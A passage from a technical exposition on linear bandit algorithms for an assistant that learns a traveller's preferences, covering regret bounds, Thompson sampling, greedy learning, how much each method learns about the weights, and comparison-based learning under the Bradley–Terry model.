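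If the weights have length $B$ instead of one, a probe loses about $B$ and the later loss is about $d^2/(2Bm)$. The best number of probes becomes $d\sqrt{T/2}/B$, but the total loss stays at $d\sqrt{2T}$. A traveller with preferences half as strong needs twice as many probes, but each probe loses half as much.

The assistant doesn't know $B$ in advance, so it can't compute the right number of probes. Zhang and colleagues (2025) solved this problem for ellipsoids. Their method begins with a warm-up in stages, each twice as long as the one before. After each stage, it estimates the weights afresh, and it ends the warm-up once the estimated length clearly exceeds what noise alone could produce. It uses that length to set the number of further probes, makes them, and then commits. Since its regret matches their lower bound up to a constant factor, mixing probes with ordinary choices can improve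 the worst-case regret on an ellipsoid by at most that factor.

The constants in the proof are large. For ten features and weights of length one, the guarantee at 10,000 decisions is about 560,000, and it improves on never learning only after roughly a million decisions. The main practical advantage is speed. In the paper's experiments, an optimistic algorithm took about 100,000 times as much computing time.

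### Short horizons

An assistant that never learns can take the option in the middle of the ball, which is worth 0, and lose $T$ in total. The calculated loss for explore-then-commit is lower only if $d\sqrt{2T}<T$, or $T>2d^2$. This threshold is 200 decisions (20 days) with ten features and 20,000 decisions (more than five years) with a hundred. Below it, the calculation gives no reason to prefer explore-then-commit to never learning.

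The real change is more gradual, because the formula $\delta^2/2$ overstates the loss when the error is large. A better approximation for the value of the committed option is $1/\sqrt{1+d^2/m}$. With this approximation, 50 probes in a horizon of 200 decisions give a total loss of about 113, compared with 200 for never learning. In a horizon of 50 decisions, 20 probes give a loss of about 38, compared with 50 for never learning. So an assistant with few decisions to make can still gain something by probing, but it loses most of what it would have lost without learning.

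The recipe guarantees nothing for horizons below $2d^2/B^2$ decisions. With ten features, even 10,000 decisions are too few when preferences are so weak that $B$ is below about 0.14. The lower bound of Zhang and colleagues has a similar short-horizon regime, in which no method can guarantee a loss below a quarter of the loss from never learning. With ten features, that regime lasts 400 decisions if $B$ is 0.1, but only four if $B$ is 1.

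### A fixed list of options

A traveller usually chooses from a list of trains rather than from a ball. Suppose the list is finite and stays the same every day. If the assistant spreads its $m$ probes well, it can reduce the standard error of every option's predicted utility to about $\sqrt{d/m}$. For a list of $d$ options that each test one feature, this is the standard error after rating each option $m/d$ times.

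The loss after committing can now be as large as the error itself. The hardest principal to serve has two top options whose utilities differ by about $\sqrt{d/m}$. They are close enough for the assistant to confuse them often, and far enough apart for the confusion to matter. So

$$R_T\;\approx\; m+T\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}},\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\quad m=\Big(\frac{T\sqrt d}{2}\Big)^{2/3},\quad\text{where}\quad R_T\approx 3m.$$

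In the running example, $m$ is 630 and the total regret is about 1,890. The difference in regret between the two kinds of menu increases with the horizon $T$, because regret grows as $T^{2/3}$ on the list and as $\sqrt T$ on the ball.

| Horizon | Probes, ball | Regret, ball | Probes, list | Regret, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 224 | 447 | 136 | 407 |
| 10,000 | 707 | 1,414 | 630 | 1,890 |
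| 1,000,000 | 7,071 | 14,142 | 13,600 | 40,700 |

The table leaves out constants for the list, so the small difference in its first row means nothing.

The menu's curvature explains the different rates. On a ball, a small error in the weights moves the chosen option slightly along the surface. At the best option, the surface is at right angles to the weights, so a short move along it barely changes the utility. On a list, a small error either leaves the choice unchanged or switches it to another option, which may be worse by as much as the error. *Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, 2008) was the first paper to show that curvature makes separate phases of probing and acting effective. Its result covers any menu formed by intersecting balls of one fixed radius, including ellipsoids but not cubes.

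The $T^{2/3}$ rate applies to the worst-case principal, and regret is lower for a typical one. Suppose the gap between the two best options varies smoothly across principals. The chance that the gap is smaller than the error is then proportional to the error, and the loss when this happens is also proportional to the error. The average loss is therefore proportional to the squared error, as on a ball. Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis proved that, for a fixed list of options with gaps of this kind, an optimistic method has average regret of order $\log^2 T$.

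Even for the worst principal, an assistant choosing from a list can avoid the $T^{2/3}$ rate by mixing probing with acting. Explore-then-commit keeps testing obviously bad options until probing ends. An adaptive method can drop them early and concentrate on the close contenders, where a wrong choice loses little. *An Optimal Algorithm for Linear Bandits* (Cesa-Bianchi and Kakade, 2011) obtains regret of order $\sqrt{Td\ln N}$ for any list of $N$ options by including a small share of well-spread probes in every round. For a list of twenty, that expression is about 550 in the running example, though it also leaves out a constant.

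### When nobody knows the horizon

The number of probes depends on $T$, which the assistant may not know in advance, because a traveller may drop it after three months or keep it for decades. An assistant on a round menu that plans for 10,000 decisions makes 707 probes. If the traveller leaves after 1,000 decisions, the regret is about 780, compared with 450 under a plan for the actual horizon. If the traveller stays for a million, the regret is about 71,000 instead of 14,000. Stopping the probes too early adds more regret here than continuing them too long, because the assistant repeats a slightly wrong choice for the rest of the horizon.

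Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis remove the dependence on $T$ by working in cycles. In cycle $c$, the assistant makes $d$ probes, updates its estimate, and then spends $c$ rounds taking the option that looks best, so the stretches between probes grow longer as the estimate improves. After the probes in cycle $c$, the assistant has made $dc$ in total, so it loses about $d/(2c)$ per round, or $d/2$ over the $c$ rounds that follow.

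With ten features, the assistant therefore loses about 10 per cycle to probes and 5 to mistakes. Over 10,000 decisions it completes 131 cycles, makes 1,310 probes and has a total regret of about 1,970, which is 40 per cent more than if it knew the horizon. The method also does not account for the strength of the principal's preferences, and its guarantee gets worse when $B$ is much larger or smaller than one.

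### Probing and acting in the same round

In each round of *Thompson sampling*, the assistant randomly draws one set of plausible weights and acts as if they were correct, so it makes no separate probes. In the linear model, it usually draws the weights from a bell curve centred on its current estimate and wider in the directions it has seldom tested.

Suppose the fast train is worth 0.5, and the assistant estimates the comfortable one at 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The assistant takes the comfortable train whenever its draw exceeds 0.5, which happens on about 37 per cent of mornings. If ratings reduce the standard deviation to 0.05 without changing the estimate, the share falls to 2 per cent. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) explains that the method works because it keeps trying every option that could plausibly be best and moves away from those that almost certainly aren't.

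When principals are drawn from the assistant's initial distribution, the average regret is of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. The general guarantee for the worst principal is weaker, at $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ times a logarithm. In the running example, the leading term is 1,000 for the average and about 3,160 for the worst principal.

The extra factor of $\sqrt d$ comes from a change that theorists make to the algorithm. The usual proof requires a fixed share of the draws to be optimistic, meaning that they value the chosen option at no less than the best option's true value. With many features, ordinary draws are rarely optimistic, so theorists widen the distribution by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, which makes the assistant probe more. *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2026) describes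 the widening as a discount on evidence. With ten features, the assistant counts each rating as a tenth of a rating. The paper also proves a lower bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ for this version, so the wider distribution can cause the extra regret.

*On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2020) gives examples in which, without the widening, Thompson sampling's regret grows linearly for a time that is exponential in $d$. *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)* (Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke, 2025) traces such failures to "trap" options, which are bad for the principal and give the learner no information.

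A travel assistant could easily get stuck on a wrong belief. If it measures every feature relative to the traveller's usual train, that train's feature vector is all zeros, so ratings of it contain no information about the weights. An assistant that wrongly believes every alternative is worse will keep booking the usual train. Its beliefs then won't change, and it will try an alternative only after an unlikely draw.

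Abeille and colleagues proved that plain Thompson sampling has regret of order $d\sqrt T\log T$ on smooth, curved menus, which contain no traps. On these menus, any draw that differs from the current estimate moves the chosen option a little, so over time the assistant collects information in every direction, whether or not the draws are optimistic.

In *forced exploration*, the learner chooses its probes by a rule instead of by how uncertain it is. In a 2009 version by Abbasi-Yadkori and coauthors, the learner probes at random in about $\sqrt T$ of the $T$ rounds and follows its current estimate in the rest. The method needs little computation, but its designer must choose a distribution of probes to suit each menu.

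Güçlü and Bose (2024), in *Tangential Randomization in Linear Bandits (TRAiL)*, replace those occasional large probes with a small one in every round. Their algorithm, TRAiL, works on smooth, curved menus as follows:

1. Estimate the weights from all past ratings and find the option that looks best.
2. Take a random step away from it in the plane that touches the menu at that point.
3. Move back to the nearest option on the menu, and take that option.

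The steps shrink over the rounds. Güçlü and Bose proved that, for a fixed number of features, regret is of order $\sqrt T\log T$ with probability at least $1-1/T$. The information in the least-tested direction also grows at least as fast as $\sqrt T$ with high probability. They connect this rate to low regret in a separate theorem.

In a rough calculation for the ball, a step of length $a$ away from the best option loses about $a^2/2$ and yields $a^2$ times the information of a full-strength probe, which loses 1. Small steps therefore lose about half as much as full probes for the same information. If the random step in round $t$ has variance $1/\sqrt{2t}$ in each sideways direction, the approximations used for explore-then-commit give the same total loss, $d\sqrt{2T}$ or 1,414, and the assistant doesn't have to know the horizon.

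The loss is also spread more evenly. By round 10,000, the random step loses only about 0.035, and the principal never faces 707 bad choices in a row. But the assistant can take small steps only if the available options include them. For example, it can propose leaving six minutes later, but it can't book a train that is 2 per cent more comfortable if no such train runs.

Curvature also lets the optimistic algorithm work with a smaller uncertainty bonus. In *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues (2026) proved that regret on smooth, curved menus is sublinear for every fixed positive setting of the bonus. The standard setting minimises the regret bound that theorists can prove, but a smaller one can produce less regret. In their simulations on a ball, with ten features and 16,300 rounds, a quarter of the standard bonus gave about 40 per cent less regret,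 even though the smaller confidence ellipsoid failed to contain the true weights in about three-quarters of the rounds.

### When the assistant never probes on purpose

When the bonus is zero, the assistant is *greedy*, meaning that it always chooses what looks best and learns only from the results. Greedy learning fails when those choices produce no evidence against the assistant's mistake. J. Michael Harrison, Bora Keskin and Assaf Zeevi analysed such a failure in 2012 for a seller who must learn how demand depends on price.

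For example, suppose that at price $p$ average daily sales are either $12.5-1.5p$ or $7.5-0.5p$, and the seller considers the two equally likely. The average of the two curves is $10-p$, so the price with the highest expected revenue is 5. But both curves give average sales of five at that price, so the sales data don't help the seller tell them apart, and the seller's beliefs and price never change. If the second curve is correct, the best price is 7.5, and the seller loses about 3 of a possible 28 in daily revenue. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, note that greedy pricing settles on such an "uninformative price" with positive probability.

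Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, found the exact condition for greedy learning to have sublinear regret when there are finitely many possible reward functions. Roughly, knowing the true average rating of any inferior option must be enough to prove that it isn't the best. The two-train example doesn't meet this condition, because knowing that the fast train is worth 0.5 doesn't rule out that the comfortable train is worth less. Greedy learning therefore succeeds only on problems where almost any reasonable algorithm would too.

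A greedy learner with a small bonus can still settle on the wrong option. Ben Yahmed and colleagues give an example with weights of $(0.25,1)$ and a diamond-shaped menu whose corners are at $(\pm1,0)$ and $(0,\pm0.5)$. The best corner is $(0,0.5)$, worth 0.5. The assistant starts with one of the longer corners, because the bonus is larger there, and learns that $(1,0)$ is worth about 0.25. If the bonus is too small to make up the difference, the assistant never tries the best corner. With a noise standard deviation of 1/8, this happens in at least 49 per cent of runs, and the assistant then loses at least 0.25 per round for ever.

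Greedy learning does better than its reputation suggests when the menu is a ball. In a simulation in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), with weights drawn at random, it had sublinear regret and beat the optimistic algorithm while using about a tenth of the computing time. The likely reason is that noise keeps shifting the estimate, and on a curved menu every shift changes the choice, so the assistant probes by accident. The guarantee of Ben Yahmed and colleagues doesn't cover the greedy case, because it becomes useless as the bonus approaches zero.

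The assistant can also learn without deliberate probing when the available options change. Suppose a delay reduces the fast train's value from 0.5 to 0.3 on one morning in five. A greedy assistant that estimates the comfortable train's value at 0.4 will take it on those mornings. Over 10,000 mornings, it would collect about 2,000 ratings of comfort without ever taking an option that looked worse, as long as its estimate stayed between 0.3 and 0.5. If the estimate fell below 0.3, perhaps because of a few careless ratings, the assistant would stop taking the comfortable train, even on mornings with delays.

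The variation must therefore be wide enough to overturn any mistaken estimate. Bastani and colleagues state this requirement as *covariate diversity*. In their model, a vector $X$ describes each new situation, and each of two options has its own unknown weights. For some positive $\lambda_0$ and every direction $u$, they require

$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb E\big[XX^\top\,\mathbf 1\{X^\top u\ge0\}\big]\Big)\;\ge\;\lambda_0 ,$$

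where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. The direction $u$ stands for the difference between the two estimated weight vectors. The condition ensures that, whatever the current estimates, each option looks better in a good share of situations, and that those situations vary in every direction.

The assistant's squared error then shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ without any deliberate probes. If near-ties between the two options are not too common, the expected loss in round $t$ shrinks at the same rate, and the total loss grows only as $\log T$. The condition can easily fail, as it can with price. Because a price is never negative, an assistant that overestimates how much a traveller minds it for one option may reject that option in every situation. With more than two options, Bastani and colleagues proved only that greedy learning succeeds with some probability.

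In a 2018 comparison by Alberto Bietti and colleagues on 524 public datasets, greedy learning beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400. This is strong evidence that natural variation is often enough for learning without deliberate probing, although medical and natural-language data vary more than one person's commute does.

Differences between users can also limit regret. Gan, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Online Learning with Diverse User Preferences* that regret stays below a constant, however long the horizon, when every option is best for some group of users. Their learner knows each user's preferences and must learn what the options are like, which is the reverse of value learning. The result would apply to an assistant that already knows its travellers' preferences and is learning about hotels.

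An assistant can rarely tell in advance whether its menus will vary enough. Bastani and colleagues proposed Greedy-First for this problem. It starts without deliberate probes and repeatedly tests whether each option's data are varied enough for the estimates to converge at the proper rate. If an option fails the test, the algorithm switches to a standard method that explores. Greedy-First achieves the same rate of regret as the standard method without assuming covariate diversity, and it probes less on average. The test also shows which option lacks evidence, so a designer could let the principal decide whether to try it or drop it.

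## Low regret does not mean knowing the weights

An assistant can choose well for a person for years and still know little about that person's preferences. Suppose that every morning it chooses between a fast train with features (speed 1, scenery 0) and a scenic bus with features (speed 0, scenery 1) for a traveller whose weights are 1 for speed and 0 for scenery. Over 10,000 mornings, it takes the train 9,980 times and the bus 20 times, so its regret is only 20. It knows the weight on speed to within about 0.01, but its estimate for scenery has a standard error of 0.22, so it can't tell whether the traveller somewhat likes or somewhat dislikes scenery. More bus rides would make the scenery estimate more precise, but each would lose one unit of utility, and the assistant is already confident that the bus is worse.

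The design matrix $V$ records this imbalance. For a direction $u$ of length one,

$$u^\top V u=\sum_{s}(x_s^\top u)^2$$

adds up how strongly each option taken so far tested that direction. The smallest value over all directions is the smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}(V)$. With noise of variance one, the standard error in the least-tested direction is about $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(V)}$. In the example the eigenvalue is 20. The weakest direction can also be a mixture of features. If dearer trains are always more comfortable, the assistant may know the joint effect of price and comfort precisely without knowing how to divide it between them.

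### Separate options

Twenty bus rides is close to the least that a good learner can get away with. Lattimore and Szepesvári considered learners whose regret grows more slowly than any power of $T$, for every principal. They proved that if an option is worse than the best one by $\Delta$, the standard error of the estimated difference must eventually fall to

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\log T}} .$$

The logarithm arises because a lasting mistake loses utility in proportion to $T$. Suppose that for another principal the bus is slightly better than the train. To keep regret low, the assistant must confuse the two principals with a probability of only about $1/T$, so the ratings must separate them by a relative entropy of about $\log T$. This relative entropy is half the squared ratio of the difference in utility between the train and the bus to its standard error, which gives the formula.

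For $\Delta=1$ and 10,000 decisions, the formula gives a standard error of 0.23, which takes about 18 bus rides to reach. A million decisions would reduce it only to 0.19. The required standard error is also proportional to $\Delta$, so the assistant can stop with a rougher estimate when an option is clearly bad. It learns that the traveller dislikes night buses, but not whether the dislike is 0.7 or 1.3.

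Low regret on a list of well-separated options guarantees only that the smallest eigenvalue of the design matrix grows at least in proportion to $\log T$. This is a long-run guarantee and does not give a bound at any particular horizon.

A poor option can still be the most informative one available, like the slow, comfortable train in the earlier example with a fast train and its near-twin. By Lattimore and Szepesvári's formula, the lowest achievable regret grows as $8\log T$ when all three trains are available. If a designer removes the slow train to protect the traveller from it, the rate rises to $200\log T$, because the assistant can then learn about comfort only from two trains that hardly differ.

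The penalty takes a long time to appear. Always choosing the near-twin loses only 0.01 per decision, or 100 over 10,000 decisions, and its total loss exceeds $200\log T$ only after about 250,000 decisions. Over longer horizons, removing bad options from a menu can greatly increase the regret from learning.

Thompson sampling, like optimism, picks the slow train too rarely, and for much the same reason. After a number of rides proportional to $\log T$, it almost never draws weights that would make the slow train best. In simulations on this menu, *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) found that methods that weigh an option's estimated loss against its uncertainty did much better than either Thompson sampling or optimism.

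### Curved menus

On a smoothly curved menu, an assistant can't settle on one option so early, because a slightly different estimate always makes a slightly different option look best. *Exploration in Linear Bandits with Rich Action Sets and its Implications* (Banerjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) proves that any learner with regret of order $\sqrt T$ on such a menu must gather information of order $\sqrt T$ in every direction. The error in the direction it knows least about is then of order $T^{-1/4}$. The result covers ellipsoids and other menus shaped like an ellipsoid near the best option.

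The proof for a sphere, with weights of length one, goes as follows.

1. If regret is at most $c\sqrt T$, the assistant can take options that are worse than the best by more than $\varepsilon$ in at most $c\sqrt T/\varepsilon$ rounds. With $\varepsilon$ equal to a large constant over $\sqrt T$, that is a small share of all rounds.
2. In the other rounds, the chosen option lies within a distance of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, or $T^{-1/4}$, of the best one. Nearly all the information therefore concerns the direction of the best option, and the least-tested direction $u$ is almost at right angles to it.
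3. Now take a second principal with weights $\theta+\alpha u$. A shift $\alpha$ of order $T^{-1/4}$ is enough to ensure that no option is nearly best for both principals.
4. Since the assistant has low regret for both, it must spend most rounds in different places for each. Its ratings must therefore separate the two principals by at least some constant amount of relative entropy.
5. That relative entropy is $\tfrac12\alpha^2\lambda_{\min}$, because the two principals differ only along $u$. So $\lambda_{\min}$ must be at least of order $1/\alpha^2$, which is $\sqrt T$.

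The argument applies only to menus where a small change in the weights changes which option is best. When the menu's curvature varies near the best option, Banerjee and colleagues still guarantee information of order $T^s$, but $s$ may be smaller than one half.

Güçlü and Bose, who designed TRAiL, proved more generally that information in the weakest direction can't grow faster than regret, and that the product of the two is at least of order $T$. A disc-shaped menu with weights of length one shows why both are true.

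Suppose the assistant takes an option on the edge of the disc at an angle $\delta$ from the best one. It loses $1-\cos\delta$ and gathers $\sin^2\delta$ of information in the sideways direction. Since $\sin^2\delta=(1-\cos\delta)(1+\cos\delta)$, the information is at most twice the loss. Options inside the disc satisfy the same limit. Over all rounds,

$$\lambda_{\min}\;\le\;2R_T .$$

For the product, note that an assistant with sideways information $\lambda$ has a squared error of at least about $1/\lambda$, and that it loses half its squared error in each round. Information never decreases, so its final value $\lambda_{\min}$ gives the smallest loss in any round, and

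$$R_T\;\ge\;\frac{T}{2\lambda_{\min}} .$$

With 10,000 decisions, the lowest regret these two limits allow is 50, and a regret of 50 requires the information to be 100 and the error 0.1. An assistant with a regret of 200 could have an error anywhere from 0.05 to 0.2, depending on whether its losses came from probing or from mistakes.

Güçlü and Bose's theorem about the product holds on average over a population of principals, and only in the long run. Information can lag for a while on menus shaped like a cube with rounded corners. Banerjee and colleagues found a case in which it grew roughly as $T^{2/5}$ although regret was of the best possible order. Güçlü and Bose showed that such a lag must end if the menu is smooth and curved enough, though it lasts longer the closer the menu comes to breaking those conditions. The product rule doesn't apply to a list of separate options, because a small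 error in the weights usually leaves the choice unchanged and loses nothing, so both regret and information can stay near $\log T$.

Fan, Tan and Wei (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Adaptive Sampling with LinUCB*, calculated the exact amount of information for the optimistic algorithm on a ball. If $\beta$ is the number that multiplies the uncertainty bonus, the information in each sideways direction approaches

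$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{2T}{d+1}} .$$

Doubling the bonus therefore doubles the information and reduces the error by about 30 per cent. The theorem requires a large bonus, so the formula may not hold for the smaller bonuses that often give less regret in practice.

Fan and colleagues call the information in the weakest direction the *effective sample size*. The table compares effective sample sizes for two features and 10,000 decisions, omitting constants for the two low-regret cases. "Even probing" means the assistant spends half its decisions testing each feature, regardless of the loss.

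| Situation | Effective sample size | Error in the weakest direction | Decisions needed to halve that error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate options, low regret | $\log T\approx 9$ | 0.33 | $10^{16}$ |
| Curved menu, low regret | $\sqrt T=100$ | 0.1 | 160,000 |
| Even probing | $T/2=5{,}000$ | 0.014 | 40,000 |

With the separate options, the assistant can decide most easily but learns the least about the weights. On the curved menu, it loses more utility because it has to keep adjusting its choice, but it also learns more about the weights from those adjustments.

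### Choosing once at the end

If a traveller wants the assistant to spend a month trying routes and then recommend a single season ticket, only the final recommendation matters. In *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) call the loss from such a recommendation *simple regret*, as opposed to the cumulative regret of the trial. They contrast a trial for a severe disease, where every patient given the wrong treatment suffers, with tests of a face cream, where the maker cares only about the formula it will sell.

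Bubeck and colleagues proved that the two aims conflict for finite lists of options. If a method guarantees cumulative regret of order $\varepsilon(n)$ after $n$ rounds, then for some arrangement of the options its simple regret is at least

$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap and $D$ is a constant that depends on the options. A method with logarithmic cumulative regret can therefore reduce its simple regret only as a power of $n$, whereas trying all options equally often reduces it exponentially. The proof considers an unlucky streak in which the best option receives nothing but bad ratings. The fewer times a method tries options that look poor, the more likely it is that such a streak will go uncorrected.

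The conflict is less serious than the formula suggests. If an assistant has tried the worse of two options just often enough to satisfy Lattimore and Szepesvári's condition at 10,000 rounds, its chance of recommending the wrong one is roughly one in 100,000. That is low enough for choosing a season ticket. Bubeck and colleagues warn that their theorem concerns large $n$. In shorter trials, a low-regret method can make better recommendations than testing every option equally, because it tests the close contenders more.

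A little more probing can also shorten a trial. Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, simulated a trial of six treatments for a population of 100 million people. The trial stopped once the evidence for one treatment was strong enough. Ordinary Thompson sampling is slow to reach that point because it gives nearly everyone the treatment that already looks best. A modified version keeps drawing until two different treatments have come up, then gives the second with a fixed probability. This greatly shortened the trial with a negligible effect on total regret.

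Estimating *how much* better one option is takes more probing than identifying the better option. David Simchi-Levi and Chonghuan Wang showed that, in the worst case, the variance of the estimate multiplied by the regret is of constant order, according to *Regret Minimization and Statistical Inference in Online Decision Making with High-dimensional Covariates* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2025). Suppose there are two options, whose values differ by $\Delta$, and the assistant tries the worse one $N$ times. The variance of the estimated difference is then about $1/N$ and the regret is $N\Delta$. Their product is about $\Delta$ whatever $N$ is, so halving the variance doubles the regret.

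This trade-off between regret and accuracy depends on the menu of options staying the same. Bastani and colleagues found that a greedy learner can have both low regret and accurate estimates when situations vary enough. Duan and colleagues proved that this is possible even with more features than rounds, as long as only a few of the features matter.

More detailed feedback can help too. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (Xie, Cao and Xu, 2026) studies options made up of several parts, as a trip combines a flight, a hotel and a transfer. It compares learners that receive one rating for the whole combination with those that receive a rating for each part. In the paper's methods, separate ratings mainly improved the estimates, while regret stayed on the same order. An assistant could therefore learn more about a traveller's weights by asking for separate ratings of the flight, hotel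 and transfer on a trip it would have booked anyway, if the traveller doesn't mind giving them.

### When the menu widens

An assistant that has learned a commuter's preferences on city trams may later have to book a flight. Suppose two flights differ only by one unit in the feature the assistant has tested least, which has a true weight of 0.2. If the assistant's estimate of that weight has an error of 0.33, it prefers the wrong flight 27 per cent of the time. With an error of 0.1 it does so about 2 per cent of the time, and with 0.014 almost never. The commuter could not detect this problem from the assistant's tram choices, which can be excellent with any of the three errors.

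The problem is worse for a feature that never varied across the old menu. Lattimore and Szepesvári assume that the options span the feature space, and describe this assumption as harmless because one can drop any direction the options don't cover. That holds for regret on a fixed menu, but if no tram has a luggage limit, dropping the luggage feature leaves the assistant with no estimate of how much the person minds such limits when it starts booking flights.

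If the designer keeps the feature, ridge regression gives it a misleading weight of exactly zero, because the method shrinks estimates towards zero and the feature has always been zero in the data. An overseer who reads only the weights can't tell whether the traveller doesn't care about luggage or the assistant has never had to consider it. The design matrix shows whether luggage has ever come up, so anyone who inspects a learned utility should see the matrix alongside the weights. Soares's safe learner could also use it to detect dimensions on which it has no data, as long as those dimensions are among its features.

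Ordinary error margins, which are based on the normal distribution, may also be invalid because the assistant's choices depended on earlier ratings. Fan and colleagues proved that these margins become valid in the long run for the optimistic algorithm on a ball, with the large bonus their theorem requires. They note that the corresponding property fails for Thompson sampling on a list of separate options unless the designer widens the distribution the method samples from.

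When a curved menu forces the assistant to learn every weight, the estimates can also be used to group similar users. Banerjee and colleagues describe a system in which each user has a separate optimistic assistant. After $n$ rounds, a central program compares the estimated weights and groups users whose estimates lie within a threshold of order $n^{-1/4}$. If the true groups are more than twice that far apart, the program sorts everyone correctly with high probability, without any extra probing. Separating groups that are half as far apart takes 16 times as many rounds. The result assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of the design matrix grows as $\sqrt n$ in nearly every run, but their main theorem proves this growth only for the average design matrix. Their simulations of Thompson sampling on a sphere support the stronger assumption.

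### Learning only what decisions need

Some researchers would say that an assistant which leaves weights unlearned is behaving correctly. Daniel Russo, Dilip Arumugam and Benjamin Van Roy have developed this view in work on *satisficing*, which means settling for an option that is good enough. They draw on rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that asks how few bits can describe a signal to within a given error. In its simplest form, the learner looks for a target option $\tilde x$ that solves

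$$\min\; I(\theta;\tilde x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\Big[\max_x x^\top\theta-\tilde x^\top\theta\Big]\le\varepsilon ,$$

where $I(\theta;\tilde x)$ is the number of bits about the weights needed to pick the target, and $\varepsilon$ is the loss the principal will tolerate.

The fast train and its near-twin differ by 0.01, and without the slow train an assistant would need roughly 184,000 rides on the near-twin to rank them reliably. A traveller with 10,000 decisions to make would never gain enough from the ranking to justify that many rides. If the traveller tolerates a loss of 0.01, the assistant needn't rank the two trains at all. Qin and Russo's theory assumes a very large population, but they similarly note that when few people will benefit, or the differences are almost undetectable, it may be better to settle quickly on an option that isn't the best.

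This is a good argument when the designer knows which decisions the assistant will face. If the menu may widen, the learning target must also include choices from menus that don't exist yet. Even so, the assistant needn't learn everything in advance. An optimistic assistant that has kept its design matrix will give flights with unfamiliar features a large uncertainty bonus, so it will start probing again when they appear. Postponing this learning is often sensible, because many possible new menus will never arrive.

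Postponing further probing until the menu changes fails when somebody copies the weights into another system without the design matrix, or when the first choice from the new menu is too important to use as a probe. An overseer who expects either should have the assistant estimate the weights more precisely beforehand. On a round menu with ten features and 10,000 decisions, an explore-then-commit assistant minimises regret by probing for 707 rounds. Extending the probing to 1,000 rounds reduces the standard error of each weight from 0.12 to 0.10 and raises total regret only from 1,414 to about 1,500. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 4,000 probes and raises total regret to about 4,100, nearly three times the minimum.

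## Learning from comparisons between two options

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, note that people often find it far easier to state a preference than to give a calibrated score. For example, a traveller may not know whether a journey deserved a 6 or a 7, but can easily say that the train was better than the coach. An assistant can therefore show the person two options and ask which one they prefer.

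A person's choices between two options need not agree with their ratings, even if their preferences are settled. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares the share of people who choose a safe option with the share whose stated valuations favour it. Even under the paper's strongest assumptions about noise and differences between people, half of all conceivable combinations of the two shares remain possible. A gap between choices and ratings is therefore weak evidence that people want different things when they choose and when they rate.

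The standard model of a comparison is the *Bradley–Terry model*, named after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives the chance that the principal prefers $x$ to $x'$ as

$$P(x\succ x')=\sigma\big((x-x')^\top\theta\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. If the two options are equally good, the principal picks each half the time. The principal picks the better option 73 per cent of the time if it is better by 1, 88 per cent if it is better by 2, and 99.3 per cent if it is better by 5.

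In a *dueling bandit*, a setting that Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims introduced in 2009, the assistant picks two options from the menu in each round, $x_t$ and $x_t'$, and learns only which one the principal prefers. There are two common ways to count the loss. If $x^*$ is the best option and $u$ is utility, then

$$\text{average regret}=u(x^*)-\frac{u(x_t)+u(x_t')}{2},\qquad \text{weak regret}=u(x^*)-\max\{u(x_t),u(x_t')\}.$$

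Average regret suits a traveller who tries both options, perhaps one on the way out and the other on the way back, while weak regret suits one who looks at both and always takes the better. A traveller who chooses with Bradley–Terry noise falls between the two. If the assistant offers the best train and one that is worse by 1, average regret is 0.5 and weak regret is 0, but this traveller picks the worse train 27 per cent of the time and so loses 0.27 on average.

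The regret from probing depends on whether the measure counts both options in a pair or only the better one, as weak regret does. Under weak regret, an assistant that has found the best option can keep it in every pair and use the other place to probe without adding regret. For a fixed list of $N$ options, *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) guarantees weak regret below a limit proportional to $N$, however long the horizon $T$. Standard bounds for regret that counts both options grow as $\log T$. The bounds for linear utility discussed here concern average regret, which is never smaller than weak regret.

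### What comparisons can't reveal

Adding a constant to every utility leaves the model's choice probabilities unchanged, so comparisons never reveal the absolute level of utility. If every hotel in town is dreadful, the assistant can learn exactly how the traveller ranks them without finding out that the traveller would rather stay at home. To learn that, it has to offer staying at home as one of the options. Features that the two options share also cancel out, so the assistant can't learn how much the traveller cares about luggage limits by comparing two trains with the same limit.

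An assistant that settles on its favourite option and shows it as both choices loses nothing if the favourite really is the best, but it also learns nothing, because an option compared with itself wins half the time whatever the weights are. A rating of the favourite would at least be evidence about that option's utility. With comparisons, the design matrix is the sum of the outer products of the differences $x_t-x_t'$, so it grows only when the assistant shows two different options.

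Comparisons also don't determine the scale of the weights. Suppose the principal's choices have a noise level $s$, so that the probability of choosing $x$ over $x'$ is $\sigma((x-x')^\top\theta/s)$. Doubling both $\theta$ and $s$ changes no probability, so a careless traveller with strong preferences can give the same answers as a careful one with mild preferences. The usual formula avoids this ambiguity by setting $s$ to one, and so measures utility in units of choice noise.

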